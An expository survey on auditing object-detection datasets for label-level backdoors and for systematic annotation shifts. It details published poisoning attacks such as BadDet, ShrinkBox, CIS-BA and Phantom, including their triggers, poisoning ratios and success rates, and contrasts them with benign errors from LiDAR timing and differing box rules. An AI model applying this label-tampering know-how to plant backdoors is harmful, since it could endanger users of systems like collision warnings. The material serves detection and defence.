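# Detecting label-level backdoors and systematic annotation shifts in object detection datasets

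## Bounding-box labels and the ways they can be wrong

Object detection means finding and naming the objects in an image. A program that does this, called a detector, learns from images in which people or other programs have marked each object with a bounding box, which is a rectangle given by four coordinates, and a class name such as "car" or "pedestrian". The boxes and class names are the dataset's labels, also called annotations. Training treats the labels as correct and adjusts the detector until its output comes close to them.

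Some labeling mistakes do much more harm than others. If annotators place an edge a few pixels too far left in some boxes and too far right in others, the errors roughly cancel out when a detector is trained on many boxes. But if they always place it inside the object's outline, the detector learns to draw boxes that are too small. A consistent error may also affect only part of the data, such as one annotator's work or pictures taken at night, and it may be deliberate. An attacker who can edit labels can cause a detector to make errors only in situations the attacker chooses, which is called a backdoor.

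### What a detector takes in and returns

Box coordinates are measured in pixels from the top-left corner of the image, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward. Some datasets store two opposite corners of the box, while others store its centre, width and height. Software libraries also differ in the order of the numbers. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, warns of a common source of bugs: image arrays in Python put the row (y) first, while many functions in OpenCV, a popular vision library, take x first. A conversion script with this bug makes the same error in every box it converts.

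The trained detector takes an unlabeled image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1, that ranks the predictions by how likely they are to be right. Many detectors first produce a cluster of near-identical boxes around each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. The classical algorithm, as described in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), keeps the highest-scoring box, suppresses every remaining box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next-highest survivor until none are left. A softer version lowers the scores of the overlapping boxes instead of setting them to zero.

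Someone has to choose the overlap threshold for NMS by hand, and *DS-Det* (2025) points out that NMS can delete the box of a real object that overlaps another. So when an auditor compares labels with a detector's output, a correct label on a half-hidden pedestrian may have no matching prediction. Some recent detectors avoid NMS. *YOLO26* (2026) describes one that learns to give a single prediction per object, as YOLOv10 did in 2024.

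### Overlap and accuracy scores

The standard measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B,G)=\frac{|B\cap G|}{|B\cup G|}$$

Here $B$ is the predicted box and $G$ is the label. The IoU is 1 when the boxes are identical and 0 when they share no area.

Suppose a label runs from x = 100 to x = 200 and from y = 50 to y = 150, a square of 100 by 100 pixels. A prediction has the right size but sits 10 pixels too far right, from x = 110 to x = 210. The two boxes share a strip 90 pixels wide and 100 high, which is 9,000 square pixels. Each has an area of 10,000, so together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 11,000, and the IoU is 9,000 / 11,000, or about 0.82. Other errors against the same label come out like this:

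| Predicted box | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels too far right | 9,000 | 11,000 | 0.82 |
| 10 pixels too far left | 9,000 | 11,000 | 0.82 |
| Every edge 5 pixels inward (90 × 90) | 8,100 | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Every edge 5 pixels outward (110 × 110) | 10,000 | 12,100 | 0.83 |
| 100 pixels too far right | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |

The first four boxes have almost the same IoU, although each is wrong in a different way. IoU measures the size of a disagreement but not its direction, which is a serious limitation when looking for errors that all point the same way. It also depends heavily on object size. Moving every edge of a 20-by-20 box inward by the same 5 pixels leaves a 10-by-10 box and an IoU of 0.25.

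To score a detector, evaluators pick an IoU threshold, often 0.50. A prediction counts as correct if it reaches that overlap with a label of the same class, and each label can match only one prediction. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects the detector found. Evaluators rank the predictions by confidence, then add them one at a time from the top, computing precision and recall at each step. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

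Suppose a detector makes four predictions on images containing three labelled cars. In order of confidence, the first matches one car with an IoU of 0.93, the second matches another with an IoU of 0.81, the third falls on empty road, and the fourth matches the last car with an IoU of 0.62. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, precision after each prediction is 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, while recall is 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. The usual calculation replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or beyond, so the precision-recall curve never rises. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 2/3 and 3/4 after that, so AP, the area under the curve, is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/4, or about 0.92. At a threshold of 0.75, the prediction with an IoU of 0.62 no longer counts as correct, so recall stops at 2/3 and AP drops to 0.67.

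Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Evaluators quote it either at one threshold or averaged over ten, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) gives the formulas, with $C$ the number of classes:

$$\mathrm{mAP}(t)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{AP}_c(t),\qquad \mathrm{mAP}(50{:}95)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9}\mathrm{mAP}(0.50+0.05j)$$

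With cars as the only class, the example scores 0.92 at the three lowest thresholds, 0.67 at the next four, 0.33 at 0.85 and 0.90, and zero at 0.95. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.61.

According to the summary in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, the ten-threshold score is the main one for COCO, a large public benchmark of everyday photographs. The same summary lists 0.50 as the threshold for the PASCAL VOC benchmark and describes 0.75 as strict. The lenient 0.50 threshold is still in use. For example, *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports mAP at 0.50 as its primary validation score. Even the strict threshold allows some error, since the 90-by-90 box in the table passes at seven of the ten thresholds, including 0.75. All of these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct.

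### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data. Label flipping is data poisoning by an adversary who can change only the labels.

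Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance scores usually reveal it. A backdoored model does what the attacker chose when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present, and otherwise behaves normally.

The NIST glossary describes that pattern as a transformation or insertion applied to the data, such as a square of white pixels. This is too narrow for label audits because a trigger can also be semantic. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists semantic triggers, which are natural attributes such as a pair of glasses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can leave every picture unaltered and mislabel a small fraction of those that already contain, say, a red car. Searching the pixels for a planted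 patch will not reveal this attack.

A label-level backdoor is a backdoor that a model learns from altered annotations, whether or not the attacker also edited the images. It is a label-only backdoor if all the images are original and the trigger is something already in the scenes. Abbasi and colleagues also describe clean-label attacks, which manipulate the images but keep plausible labels, so checking the labels will not expose them.

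Researchers describe most published attacks with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. The poisoning ratio is the share of eligible training examples that the attacker altered, though Abbasi and colleagues divide by the whole training set. The choice of denominator can change the ratio a lot. If 50 of the 1,000 bus boxes in a dataset of 100,000 boxes have false labels, the ratio is 5% when divided by the bus boxes and 0.05% when divided by all boxes.

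### A model of edge errors

Habit, software faults and tampering all fit one equation, at least where the position of an edge is concerned:

observed edge = true edge + shift + random error

For edge $j$ (left, top, right or bottom) of box $i$, this becomes

$$o_{ij}=t_{ij}+s_j(c_i)+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $c_i$ stands for the circumstances of the box: who drew it, its class, the camera, whatever else is in the picture. The random error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ differs from box to box and averages out to zero. The shift $s_j$ has a consistent direction and may depend on $c_i$.

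If the shift is zero everywhere, the labels contain only random error. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average over $n$ boxes typically differs from zero by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 400 boxes and a standard deviation of 4 pixels, that is 0.2 pixels.

An overall shift is the same for every box, so averaging does not remove it. If the random spread is 4 pixels, a shift of 1 pixel is undetectable in any single box, but in the average of 400 boxes it is five times the expected noise. Measuring the shift this way requires knowing the true edge positions $t$, and the annotation file contains only the observed positions $o$.

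A conditional shift affects only the boxes that meet some condition. Suppose 2% of the boxes are shifted by 5 pixels. The average over the whole dataset moves by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 pixels, which is too small to distinguish from the noise in a 400-box sample. Only eight boxes in that sample carry the shift. Their average would be about 5 pixels, give or take 1.4, and would stand out if the auditor knew which eight to check, but finding the condition that identifies them is usually the hard part.

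A backdoor, in these terms, is a conditional shift or relabelling whose condition an attacker chose. The equation has no term for intent, so an annotator who handled all the night images and drew tight boxes could produce the same numbers as an attacker who shrank the boxes in night images. Reese and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in trained models. When a network consistently misclassifies one category, it can be hard to tell whether it contains a backdoor or is just badly trained, and such false alarms were a major problem throughout their work. They also describe "natural" backdoors, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from shortcuts in data that nobody tampered with, such as cows that always stand on grass.

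Errors have to be averaged separately for each of the four edges. Because x increases to the right and y downward, the 90-by-90 box in the table has errors of +5 pixels on its left and top edges and −5 on its right and bottom edges. The average over all four is zero, so a dataset of badly shrunken boxes would look perfect. A box that is 10 pixels too far right has an error of +10 on both its left and right edges, so the signs distinguish a shifted box from a shrunken one.

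The model also assumes a true edge exists. For a car half hidden behind a van, the edge depends on whether the annotation rules require a box around the visible part or the whole car. Two careful annotators who follow different rules will draw boxes that look shifted relative to each other.

### Changes to class, presence and position

A detection label can have a misplaced edge or the wrong class name, an object can have no box, or a box can contain no object. The last three errors can't be measured as a distance between edges, so an auditor compares how often they occur, for instance by comparing the share of pedestrians without a box in night images with the share in daytime images.

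Attack research covers the same ground. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, showed backdoors that made a detector report an object that was not there, miss one that was, or give the wrong class to one object or to every object in the image. None of the four moved a box. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA for which NIST helped run the tests, added that case. Its February 2023 detection round contained roughly 500 trained detectors, and NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* page sorts their triggers into four types:

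| Label change | TrojAI trigger type | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Class changed | Misclassification | One box, or every box of a class, takes the attacker's class |
| Box deleted | Evasion | One box, or every box of a class, disappears |
| Box added | Injection | A box appears around the trigger itself |
| Box moved or resized | Localization | The box moves up, down, left or right by its own size |

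The triggers in that round were polygons or colour filters, and some worked only with a particular colour, texture or shape, or at a particular place on the object. In a label audit, the condition $c_i$ can therefore combine several attributes. If the labels are shifted only for signs with a red square on the lower half, splitting the dataset by colour alone mixes the affected boxes with many correct ones and dilutes the shift.

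TrojAI's results apply only partly to label audits. The teams mostly had to judge finished models, for which scanning methods exist, and Reese and colleagues describe the search for poisoned data as largely outside the programme's initial scope. The localization trigger is also an extreme case. It moves a 100-pixel box by 100 pixels, as in the last row of the IoU table, so the box no longer overlaps its object and fails at every threshold. Anyone who opened the image would see the error. An annotator who draws slightly tight boxes produces errors closer to the 90-by-90 row, as can an attack such as ShrinkBox, which shrinks boxes but leaves them on their objects. A method that catches TrojAI's large displacement may still miss a shift of 5 pixels.

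## What deliberate label tampering changes and what trace it leaves

The earliest detection backdoors relied on labels that plainly contradict the picture. Chan and colleagues assumed an attacker who edits a small part of a dataset's images and labels, publishes the result online and has no access to the victim's training. They pasted a small chessboard pattern into some images and changed the labels to suit one of four goals. They drew a "person" box around the pattern to make the detector report people who weren't there. Two of the attacks aimed to make it confuse classes. In both, they renamed every box in the image to "person" and left the coordinates alone, but one had the pattern on each object and the other had it once in the corner of the image. To hide people, they put the pattern on each person and deleted that person's box.

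Adding boxes worked best. When Chan and colleagues altered 10% of the training images this way, the detector reported a false person at 95% to 98% of the patterns, depending on the model and dataset. Deleting boxes in 20% of images succeeded in 55% to 80% of cases. Renaming boxes in 30% of images succeeded in 59% to 88% of cases with a pattern on each object, and in 47% to 76% with one pattern in the corner. Anyone who opens an altered image can see that its labels are wrong, and some of the tampering would show up even in the annotation file. The added boxes all measured 30 by 60 pixels, which would stand out in a count of box sizes. After renaming, at least 30% of the images had only people in their labels.

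*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the renaming attack on COCO with three detectors. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered objects by the original measure, which counts how often the detector reports the false class. But the detectors still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of those objects, so the backdoor often added a false detection without removing the correct one. A detector that reports one object as both a car and a person is still malfunctioning, but Dunnett and colleagues conclude that tampering with the data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. Their own attack also changes the training procedure.

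In another attack with a pasted pattern, *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make objects disappear by setting the width and height of each altered box to zero while keeping its class and centre. No legitimate box has zero area, so a simple search of the annotation file finds every one. Finding none is only weak evidence that the labels are clean, because Dunnett and colleagues got broadly similar success rates when they deleted the boxes outright.

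An auditor can't count on seeing the pattern either. Shin (2024), in *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, used an invisible pattern and deleted or renamed boxes as before. A pattern inside one box also reached into any box that overlapped it, so Shin altered those boxes too, then any that overlapped them, and so on. When boxes are deleted this way, whole groups of overlapping objects are left unlabelled while objects elsewhere in the image keep their boxes.

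Clean-label attacks leave no trace in the labels. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) changed only images and reported a success rate above 92% on COCO with a poisoning ratio of 5%. Dunnett and colleagues measured success rates of 32% to 38% for the disappearance version of this attack when they scaled the pattern to the size of each object.

### Boxes that are slightly too small

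*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) is meant to alter labels in a way that a person looking at the picture would accept. Every object keeps its box and class, but some boxes are too small. The attack targets a cheap form of collision warning for cars that have a camera but no radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). A detector finds the vehicles ahead, and a small second network, DECADE, estimates the distance to each one from features of its box, such as height and width. If a car's box is too small, DECADE overestimates the distance, so the warning may come late or not at all.

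The attacker in this study can edit some of the training images and their labels, and the model is then trained normally. Shahzad and colleagues used KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes, with 6,699 training images and 35,450 boxes. They altered only cars that were 10 to 60 metres away, fully inside the image and at most partly hidden. This left 14,800 eligible boxes, and every poisoning ratio they report is a share of these. Their main result uses a ratio of 4%, which is 592 boxes, or 1.7% of all boxes in the training set.

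To decide how far to shrink each box, they fitted a curve that predicts a car's distance $d$ from the height $h$ of its box:

$$d=\frac{k}{h}+c$$

where $k$ and $c$ are constants learned from the data. An altered box gets the height at which this curve puts the car 5 metres farther away. Its width shrinks by the same percentage, so the box keeps its proportions and a check of aspect ratios finds nothing.

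The amount of shrinkage therefore depends on distance. If $c$ is zero, the new height is $d/(d+5)$ times the old one, and a positive $c$ makes the box smaller still. If the box also keeps its centre, its IoU with the honest box is that fraction squared:

| Distance by the curve | Height left | IoU with the honest box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 67% | 0.44 |
| 20 m | 80% | 0.64 |
| 40 m | 89% | 0.79 |
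| 60 m | 92% | 0.85 |

The error is obvious at 10 metres, where the box loses a third of its height and would fail even the lenient IoU threshold of 0.50 against the correct label. The box that Shahzad and colleagues print to show how hard the change is to notice has lost 34% of its area, about what the rule gives at 20 metres. At 60 metres the box is only 8% too short, which could easily be the result of careless annotation.

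This kind of tampering doesn't move box edges by a fixed number of pixels or a fixed fraction of box size, but it always moves them inward. Each altered box is the size expected for an object 5 metres farther away. An auditor can check for this in KITTI because the dataset includes measured distances. On unaltered validation boxes, the curve relating box size to distance was off by 1.69 metres on average, so an extra 5 metres would be noticeable in a group of altered boxes and often in a single one. It would almost disappear in an average over the whole dataset, because only 1.7% of the boxes are altered.

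Standard accuracy scores don't measure whether the detector has learned to shrink boxes, so Shahzad and colleagues defined their own success rate. They put the trigger on all 1,701 eligible cars in the validation set and ran the detector. They then matched its predictions to the shrunken boxes, requiring an IoU of 0.6, and compared heights. An attack on a matched car succeeds if

$$h_{\text{pred}}<h_{\text{shrunk}}+(1-X)\,(h_{\text{honest}}-h_{\text{shrunk}})$$

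where $X$ sets the strictness. Suppose the honest box is 100 pixels high and the shrunken one 80. With $X$ at 0.5, any predicted height below 90 counts as a success, meaning that the prediction is closer to the false label than to the true one. With $X$ at 0.9 it has to be below 82.

The paper doesn't discuss that its matching step leaves some failed attacks out of the published rate. If a detector ignores the trigger and draws the correct box around a car at 10 metres, that box has an IoU of only 0.44 with the shrunken one, so it isn't matched and the failure isn't counted. By the arithmetic in the table, this happens for every car closer than about 17 metres. Cars that the detector misses altogether aren't counted either. The published rate is therefore a share of matched predictions rather than of all triggered cars, and it may be too high for nearby cars, which matter most in collision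 avoidance.

With 4% of eligible boxes altered, the attack success rate on the medium-sized YOLOv9 detector reached 96%, apparently at the loosest setting, $X$ = 0.5. Stricter settings gave lower rates. With 1% altered (148 boxes), success ranged from 31% for the smallest YOLOv10 model to 87% for the medium one. Larger models learned the false association more readily, so an auditor who tests the labels by training a small model could underestimate the harm.

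The average error in estimated distance rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres when Shahzad and colleagues trained a YOLOv9 model with half of the eligible boxes (7,400) altered. The 4% model's error was probably close to this, since they report that success rates of 95% or more went with errors of at least 5 metres. They argue that an error longer than an average car (4.5 metres) could delay or suppress a warning. This is plausible, but they did not test a warning system.

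Shahzad and colleagues' claim that the attack escapes inspection has much weaker support. Their example of an inconspicuous shrunken box assumes an invisible trigger. In their experiments, the trigger was an opaque picture of a Pokéball at the centre of each altered car, 40% as high as the box. Anyone who looked at one of these cars would notice it. They report no trial with human inspectors and tested no defence. They found little change in mAP at ratios of 5% or more, but this mAP compares predictions with labels that are also shrunken.

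They also describe ShrinkBox as the first backdoor aimed at box size, to their knowledge, but *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already targeted the size of three-dimensional boxes. It attacked detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, and one of its two goals was to shrink the predicted boxes around vehicles. The trigger was a plain-coloured patch in the camera image, which could be reproduced as a sticker on a real vehicle. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with a reflective coating that LiDAR picks up, and assumed that the attacker tampers with a public dataset. Shrunken labels should be easier to find in three-dimensional data, because each box gives an object's size in metres, which an auditor can compare with the sizes of real cars, whereas a car's height in pixels depends on its distance.

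### Labels altered according to what else is in the scene

The label-altering attacks described so far also alter pictures, which gives an auditor a second place to look. Someone who only supplies the labels, such as a contractor paid to annotate a company's own photographs, can't paste anything into the images. The idea that they could still plant a backdoor comes from image classification. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor* describes a 2023 attack by Kangjie Chen and colleagues on models that list everything present in a picture. The trigger is a combination of objects already in the picture, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker changes the labels of pictures that contain all three, and the trained model then misses the traffic light, reports a truck that isn't there or calls the car a truck.

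*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends this to ordinary classification, where each picture has a single label. In the paper's example, every picture taken on a cloudy day carries the same false label, so the model may learn to associate clouds with that label. The experiments used a less recognisable condition, a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom-right corner of the image. An auditor could split the data by weather, class and time of day without finding it.

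In FLIP, another label-only attack, the attacker chooses false labels so that the trained model will respond to a trigger that doesn't appear in any training image. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They used 1,500 false labels, or 3% of the total. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the model classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about three percentage points. With a small corner patch as the trigger, they measured a success rate of 32%, compared with a published rate of 99.9%.

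The false labels were unevenly spread. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 fell on pictures of trucks, about a quarter of that class. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 fell on dogs and 1,499 were "cat". An auditor who had corrected labels would see this concentration immediately in a table comparing them with the originals. How suspicious it looks depends on the two classes. Even a model trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of the triggered trucks as deer. Hundreds of dogs labelled "cat" might therefore be honest mistakes, but it is hard to explain hundreds of trucks labelled "deer" that way.

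In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) brought label-only backdoors to object detection. The attacker edits only the labels, and the trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. They counted a pair as a match when the top of the person's box lay between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box lay within the umbrella box's width. Of the 118,287 training images in COCO, 1,779 (1.5%) contained this arrangement, with 3,645 person–umbrella pairs. Zhao and colleagues relabeled the person in each pair as "stop sign" in one version of the attack and deleted the person's box in another.

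The resulting detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, were tested on nine videos. In the six that showed someone holding an umbrella steadily in different light and at different angles and distances, the attack succeeded in about 99% of frames on average. In the other three, the umbrella's position kept changing, and the average success rates in frames that met the condition were between 95% and 98%. When the condition was not met, the detectors still misbehaved in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% in one video. Most of these errors happened when the umbrella was close to meeting the condition. On ordinary COCO images, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 fell by at most 0.9 points. The three videos with a moving umbrella featured only two people and two umbrellas in total, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work with other people, umbrellas and streets.

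Zhao and colleagues report that the backdoor evaded three existing defences, but these examine the trained model or its inputs, not the training labels. The labels contain quite a lot of evidence of the tampering, because the researchers altered every pair that met the condition. The tampered dataset therefore has no correctly labelled person under an umbrella in that position. If such pairs occur in the 5,000 validation images at the original rate, there should be about 154 of them, while the much larger training set has none. In the renamed version, the training set would also have thousands of stop signs under umbrellas. Random inspection also has a fair chance of finding the tampering, since about three in every 200 images contain an altered pair and few people would overlook a person labelled "stop sign".

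Deleting the person's box is harder to notice because it leaves an umbrella with nobody labeled under it, which also happens in untampered images of beaches and cafés. Zhao and colleagues also attacked both objects at once. One of these attacks deleted both boxes and succeeded in 95% of frames on average. An auditor would then find no trace of the pair in the annotation file and would have to compare the file with the images.

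Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom*, also use a relation between objects as the trigger. Their backdoor responds when an object of one chosen class overlaps an object of another, such as a person standing in front of a sheep. It exploits non-maximum suppression, the removal of duplicate boxes. The honest label stays in place, and the attacker adds other boxes around the same object. The supplement to *Phantom* lists what each variant adds:

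| Intended error | Boxes added to the labels |
|---|---|
| Wrong class | One, overlapping the object, with the false class |
| Wrong position | One, shifted to the right, with the object's own class |
| False extra object | Two, one to each side, one with the object's own class and one with the false class |
| Object disappears | None |

Besides changing labels, Huo and colleagues add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that the detector's confidence scores come out in the order the attack needs. Someone who only supplies annotations can't add this term. The disappearance variant changes no labels, so its effect must come from the altered training. For the other variants, the supplement doesn't report results from changing the labels alone. The attack also fails on detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression.

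For the variant that moves the box, Huo and colleagues report success rates of 79% to 83% on COCO and 93% to 95% on PASCAL VOC, across four versions of YOLO. Overall mAP on COCO hardly changed, but AP for the attacked class fell by 10 to 12 points, so a user who checked per-class scores would have reason to suspect tampering. The added boxes are also visible in the annotation file, where one sheep has two heavily overlapping "sheep" boxes and the extra one is always to the right. Untampered datasets also contain duplicate boxes and sheep that stand close together, but in those the second box should not always be on the same side.

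None of these studies tested a backdoor that uses labels alone to teach a detector to shift box edges slightly depending on the scene, but its parts have been shown separately. Shahzad and colleagues showed that a detector can learn to shrink boxes when it sees a trigger, and Zhao and colleagues showed that the trigger can be an arrangement of ordinary objects. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports label-only backdoors in regression, where a model predicts numbers instead of classes, that reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. Detectors also predict box coordinates by regression, so an auditor should allow for the combination, which would leave neither a patch in the images nor a label that obviously contradicts them.

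The table lists the documented attacks by what the attacker edits and what an auditor could find.

| Attack | Attacker edits | Change to the labels | Condition | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet | Images and labels | Boxes added, renamed or deleted | Pasted pattern | Labels contradict the picture; added boxes all have one size |
| Zero-size boxes (Luo and colleagues) | Images and labels | Width and height set to zero | Pasted pattern | Boxes with no area in the annotation file |
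| Invisible pattern (Shin) | Images and labels | Boxes deleted or renamed | Pattern the eye can't pick out | Wrong or missing labels in clusters of overlapping objects |
| ShrinkBox | Images and labels | Car boxes shrunk in proportion | Patch on the car | Visible patch; edge errors point inward; box too small for the measured distance |
| FLIP (classification) | Labels | Class changed | Absent from the training images | False labels concentrated between two classes |
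| CIS-BA | Labels | Person renamed or deleted, sometimes the umbrella too | Person under an umbrella | A common arrangement missing from the labels; odd pairs such as stop sign and umbrella; nothing in the file if both boxes are gone |
| Phantom | Labels and training loss | Overlapping boxes added, or no change | Overlap between two chosen classes | Two or three boxes on one object, at consistent offsets; none if the aim is disappearance |
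| Clean-label attack (Cheng and colleagues) | Images | None | Pasted pattern | None in the labels |

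## Systematic shifts that arise without an attacker

Untampered datasets also contain boxes that are off in a consistent direction, so a shift alone is not evidence of an attack. One of the best-measured examples comes from 3D datasets for self-driving vehicles, where a box can fit the sensor data closely and still be more than a metre out of place.

### Boxes fitted to the wrong moment

A rotating LiDAR typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but the dataset gives every box in that scan the same reference time. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 3 metres during one scan. If an annotator fits a box around laser points that hit the car 30 milliseconds after the reference time, the box ends up 0.9 metres ahead of where the car was at the reference time. For a car driving straight at a steady speed $v$,

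$$\text{shift along the direction of travel}=v\,\Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time the sensor captured the points minus the reference time. Points captured early put the box too far back. A parked car has no shift at all.

In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found this error in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one. They suspect that annotators fitted each box to one set of laser points without considering when the sensor had captured them.

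To recover the right positions, they estimated each object's position, heading, speed, acceleration and rate of turn at every reference time. Their motion model assumes that acceleration and rate of turn stay constant from one annotated frame to the next. For each candidate set of values, the method moves the laser points to where they would have been at the reference time. It then scores the candidate on how closely the object's path follows the motion model, what share of the moved points falls inside the box, and how near those points lie to one of the box's faces. A small extra term favours boxes farther from the recording vehicle, because lasers hit only the near side of an object and the method might otherwise fit the far side of the box to those points. The search starts from the original label and leaves the box size unchanged. It tries small changes to the other values, keeps any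 that improve the score, and takes smaller steps when none does.

The method is slow, so Justo Miro and colleagues corrected only ten sequences from each dataset. For Argoverse 2, they chose the ten with the fastest traffic. The table covers objects moving at 3 metres per second or more. "Spread" means three standard deviations of the difference between the original and corrected positions.

| Dataset | Average speed | Spread along travel | Spread across travel | Original boxes tend to be |
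|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 11.1 m/s | 1.36 m | 0.55 m | Too far ahead |
| MAN TruckScenes | 13.6 m/s | 2.54 m | 1.19 m | Too far back |
| Private dataset | 15.6 m/s | 2.17 m | 0.69 m | Too far back |

The largest errors were about 2.5 metres. Their direction depends on how the reference time is defined in each dataset. In Argoverse 2, the sensors capture every point between 0 and 100 milliseconds after the reference time, so bad timing can only push a box forward. In the other two datasets, the offsets run from −50 to +50 milliseconds and the sensors scan the busier side of the road before the reference time, so most boxes lag behind. If an auditor pooled the three datasets, some of the shift would cancel out. The errors grew with speed but not with distance from the recording vehicle, as expected if timing caused them.

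Timing probably doesn't explain all of the error. At the average speed in MAN TruckScenes, a vehicle covers 0.68 metres in 50 milliseconds, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.85 metres. Some of the rest may come from the correction itself, because Justo Miro and colleagues had no independently measured positions and treated their corrected boxes as the truth. They report that the corrected boxes contain 18% to 30% more of the motion-adjusted laser points than the originals, but this is weak confirmation because the method searches for boxes that contain as many of these points as possible.

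They also tested how errors of this size affect benchmark scores by adding random errors with the measured spread to the Argoverse 2 validation labels and rescoring a published detector, VoxelNeXt. Its AP fell from 30.5 to 26.0. On the original labels, it had led the previous best method, FSD, by 2.3 points (30.5 to 28.2), so the drop was about twice the lead. They didn't rescore FSD on the altered labels, so the test doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. It may also overstate the effect, since it applied the spread from the ten fastest sequences to the whole validation set. The added errors were random, whereas a detector trained on consistently shifted labels can learn the shift and lose little AP on labels that share it.

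Most other driving datasets don't record when the sensor captured each laser point, so this fault is very hard to diagnose in them. An auditor can expose the ShrinkBox attack by comparing the size of a car's box with its recorded distance, but this fault may make the recorded distance of a moving car wrong by a metre or more.

### Different rules for what a box covers

In some datasets, annotators draw a box around the whole object, and in others they draw it around the visible part. For a car half hidden behind a van, those two boxes have an IoU of 0.50 and differ only on the hidden side.

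*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) defines a perfect box as the smallest one that contains all visible parts of the object. Its annotators worked on one class at a time and saw two correct examples before each session. For a fifth of the 600 classes, they also saw common mistakes. They could draw a single box around five or more heavily overlapping objects and mark it as a group. A script that ignores the group mark would treat these as badly oversized boxes. *Observing Quietly, Assisting Precisely* (2026) also bases boxes on the visible parts, and when something in front splits an object in two, it requires one box around all the pieces.

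*Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna et al., 2024) compared seven driving datasets and found annotation mismatches between almost every pair. Annotators for nuImages had to box the whole object, estimating any hidden parts, while those for Waymo's dataset boxed only what they could see. Waymo's boxes for construction vehicles include the hydraulic arm, but nuImages' boxes leave it out. In Waymo, a "cyclist" is a rider and bicycle together, and parked bicycles get no box. Some datasets generate 2D boxes by projecting 3D ones onto the image, which often makes them too large, and simulated datasets include boxes for objects that no human annotator could have seen.

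To measure the disagreement, Liao and colleagues had experts resize or remove boxes in small samples to follow another dataset's rules. On 114 images from nuScenes, whose 2D boxes come from 3D ones, the experts applied the rules of nuImages, a sister dataset recorded with the same sensors. The original nuScenes labels, treated as a detector's predictions, scored an mAP of 24.4 against the redone labels. Most of the loss came from badly fitting boxes. In a second test, nuImages' bicycle labels scored 24.3 against labels redone under Waymo's rules, because about nine in ten of the boxes were on bicycles that Waymo doesn't label.

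Resizing all the boxes by the same amount doesn't fix this. When Liao and colleagues rescaled the nuScenes boxes so that their average height and width matched those in nuImages, the score fell from 24.4 to 6.5. Average box size depends on which objects the cameras recorded and how far away they were, as well as on the annotation rules. Projection also enlarges some boxes more than others.

Class names cause similar trouble. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) points out that Waymo's single "vehicle" class covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. A "police vehicle" in nuImages would be either a car or a motorcycle in Cityscapes. Anyone who merges these two datasets and maps police vehicles to cars will mislabel every police motorcycle. In the annotation file, this error looks just like an attack that renames one kind of object.

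### Habit and fatigue

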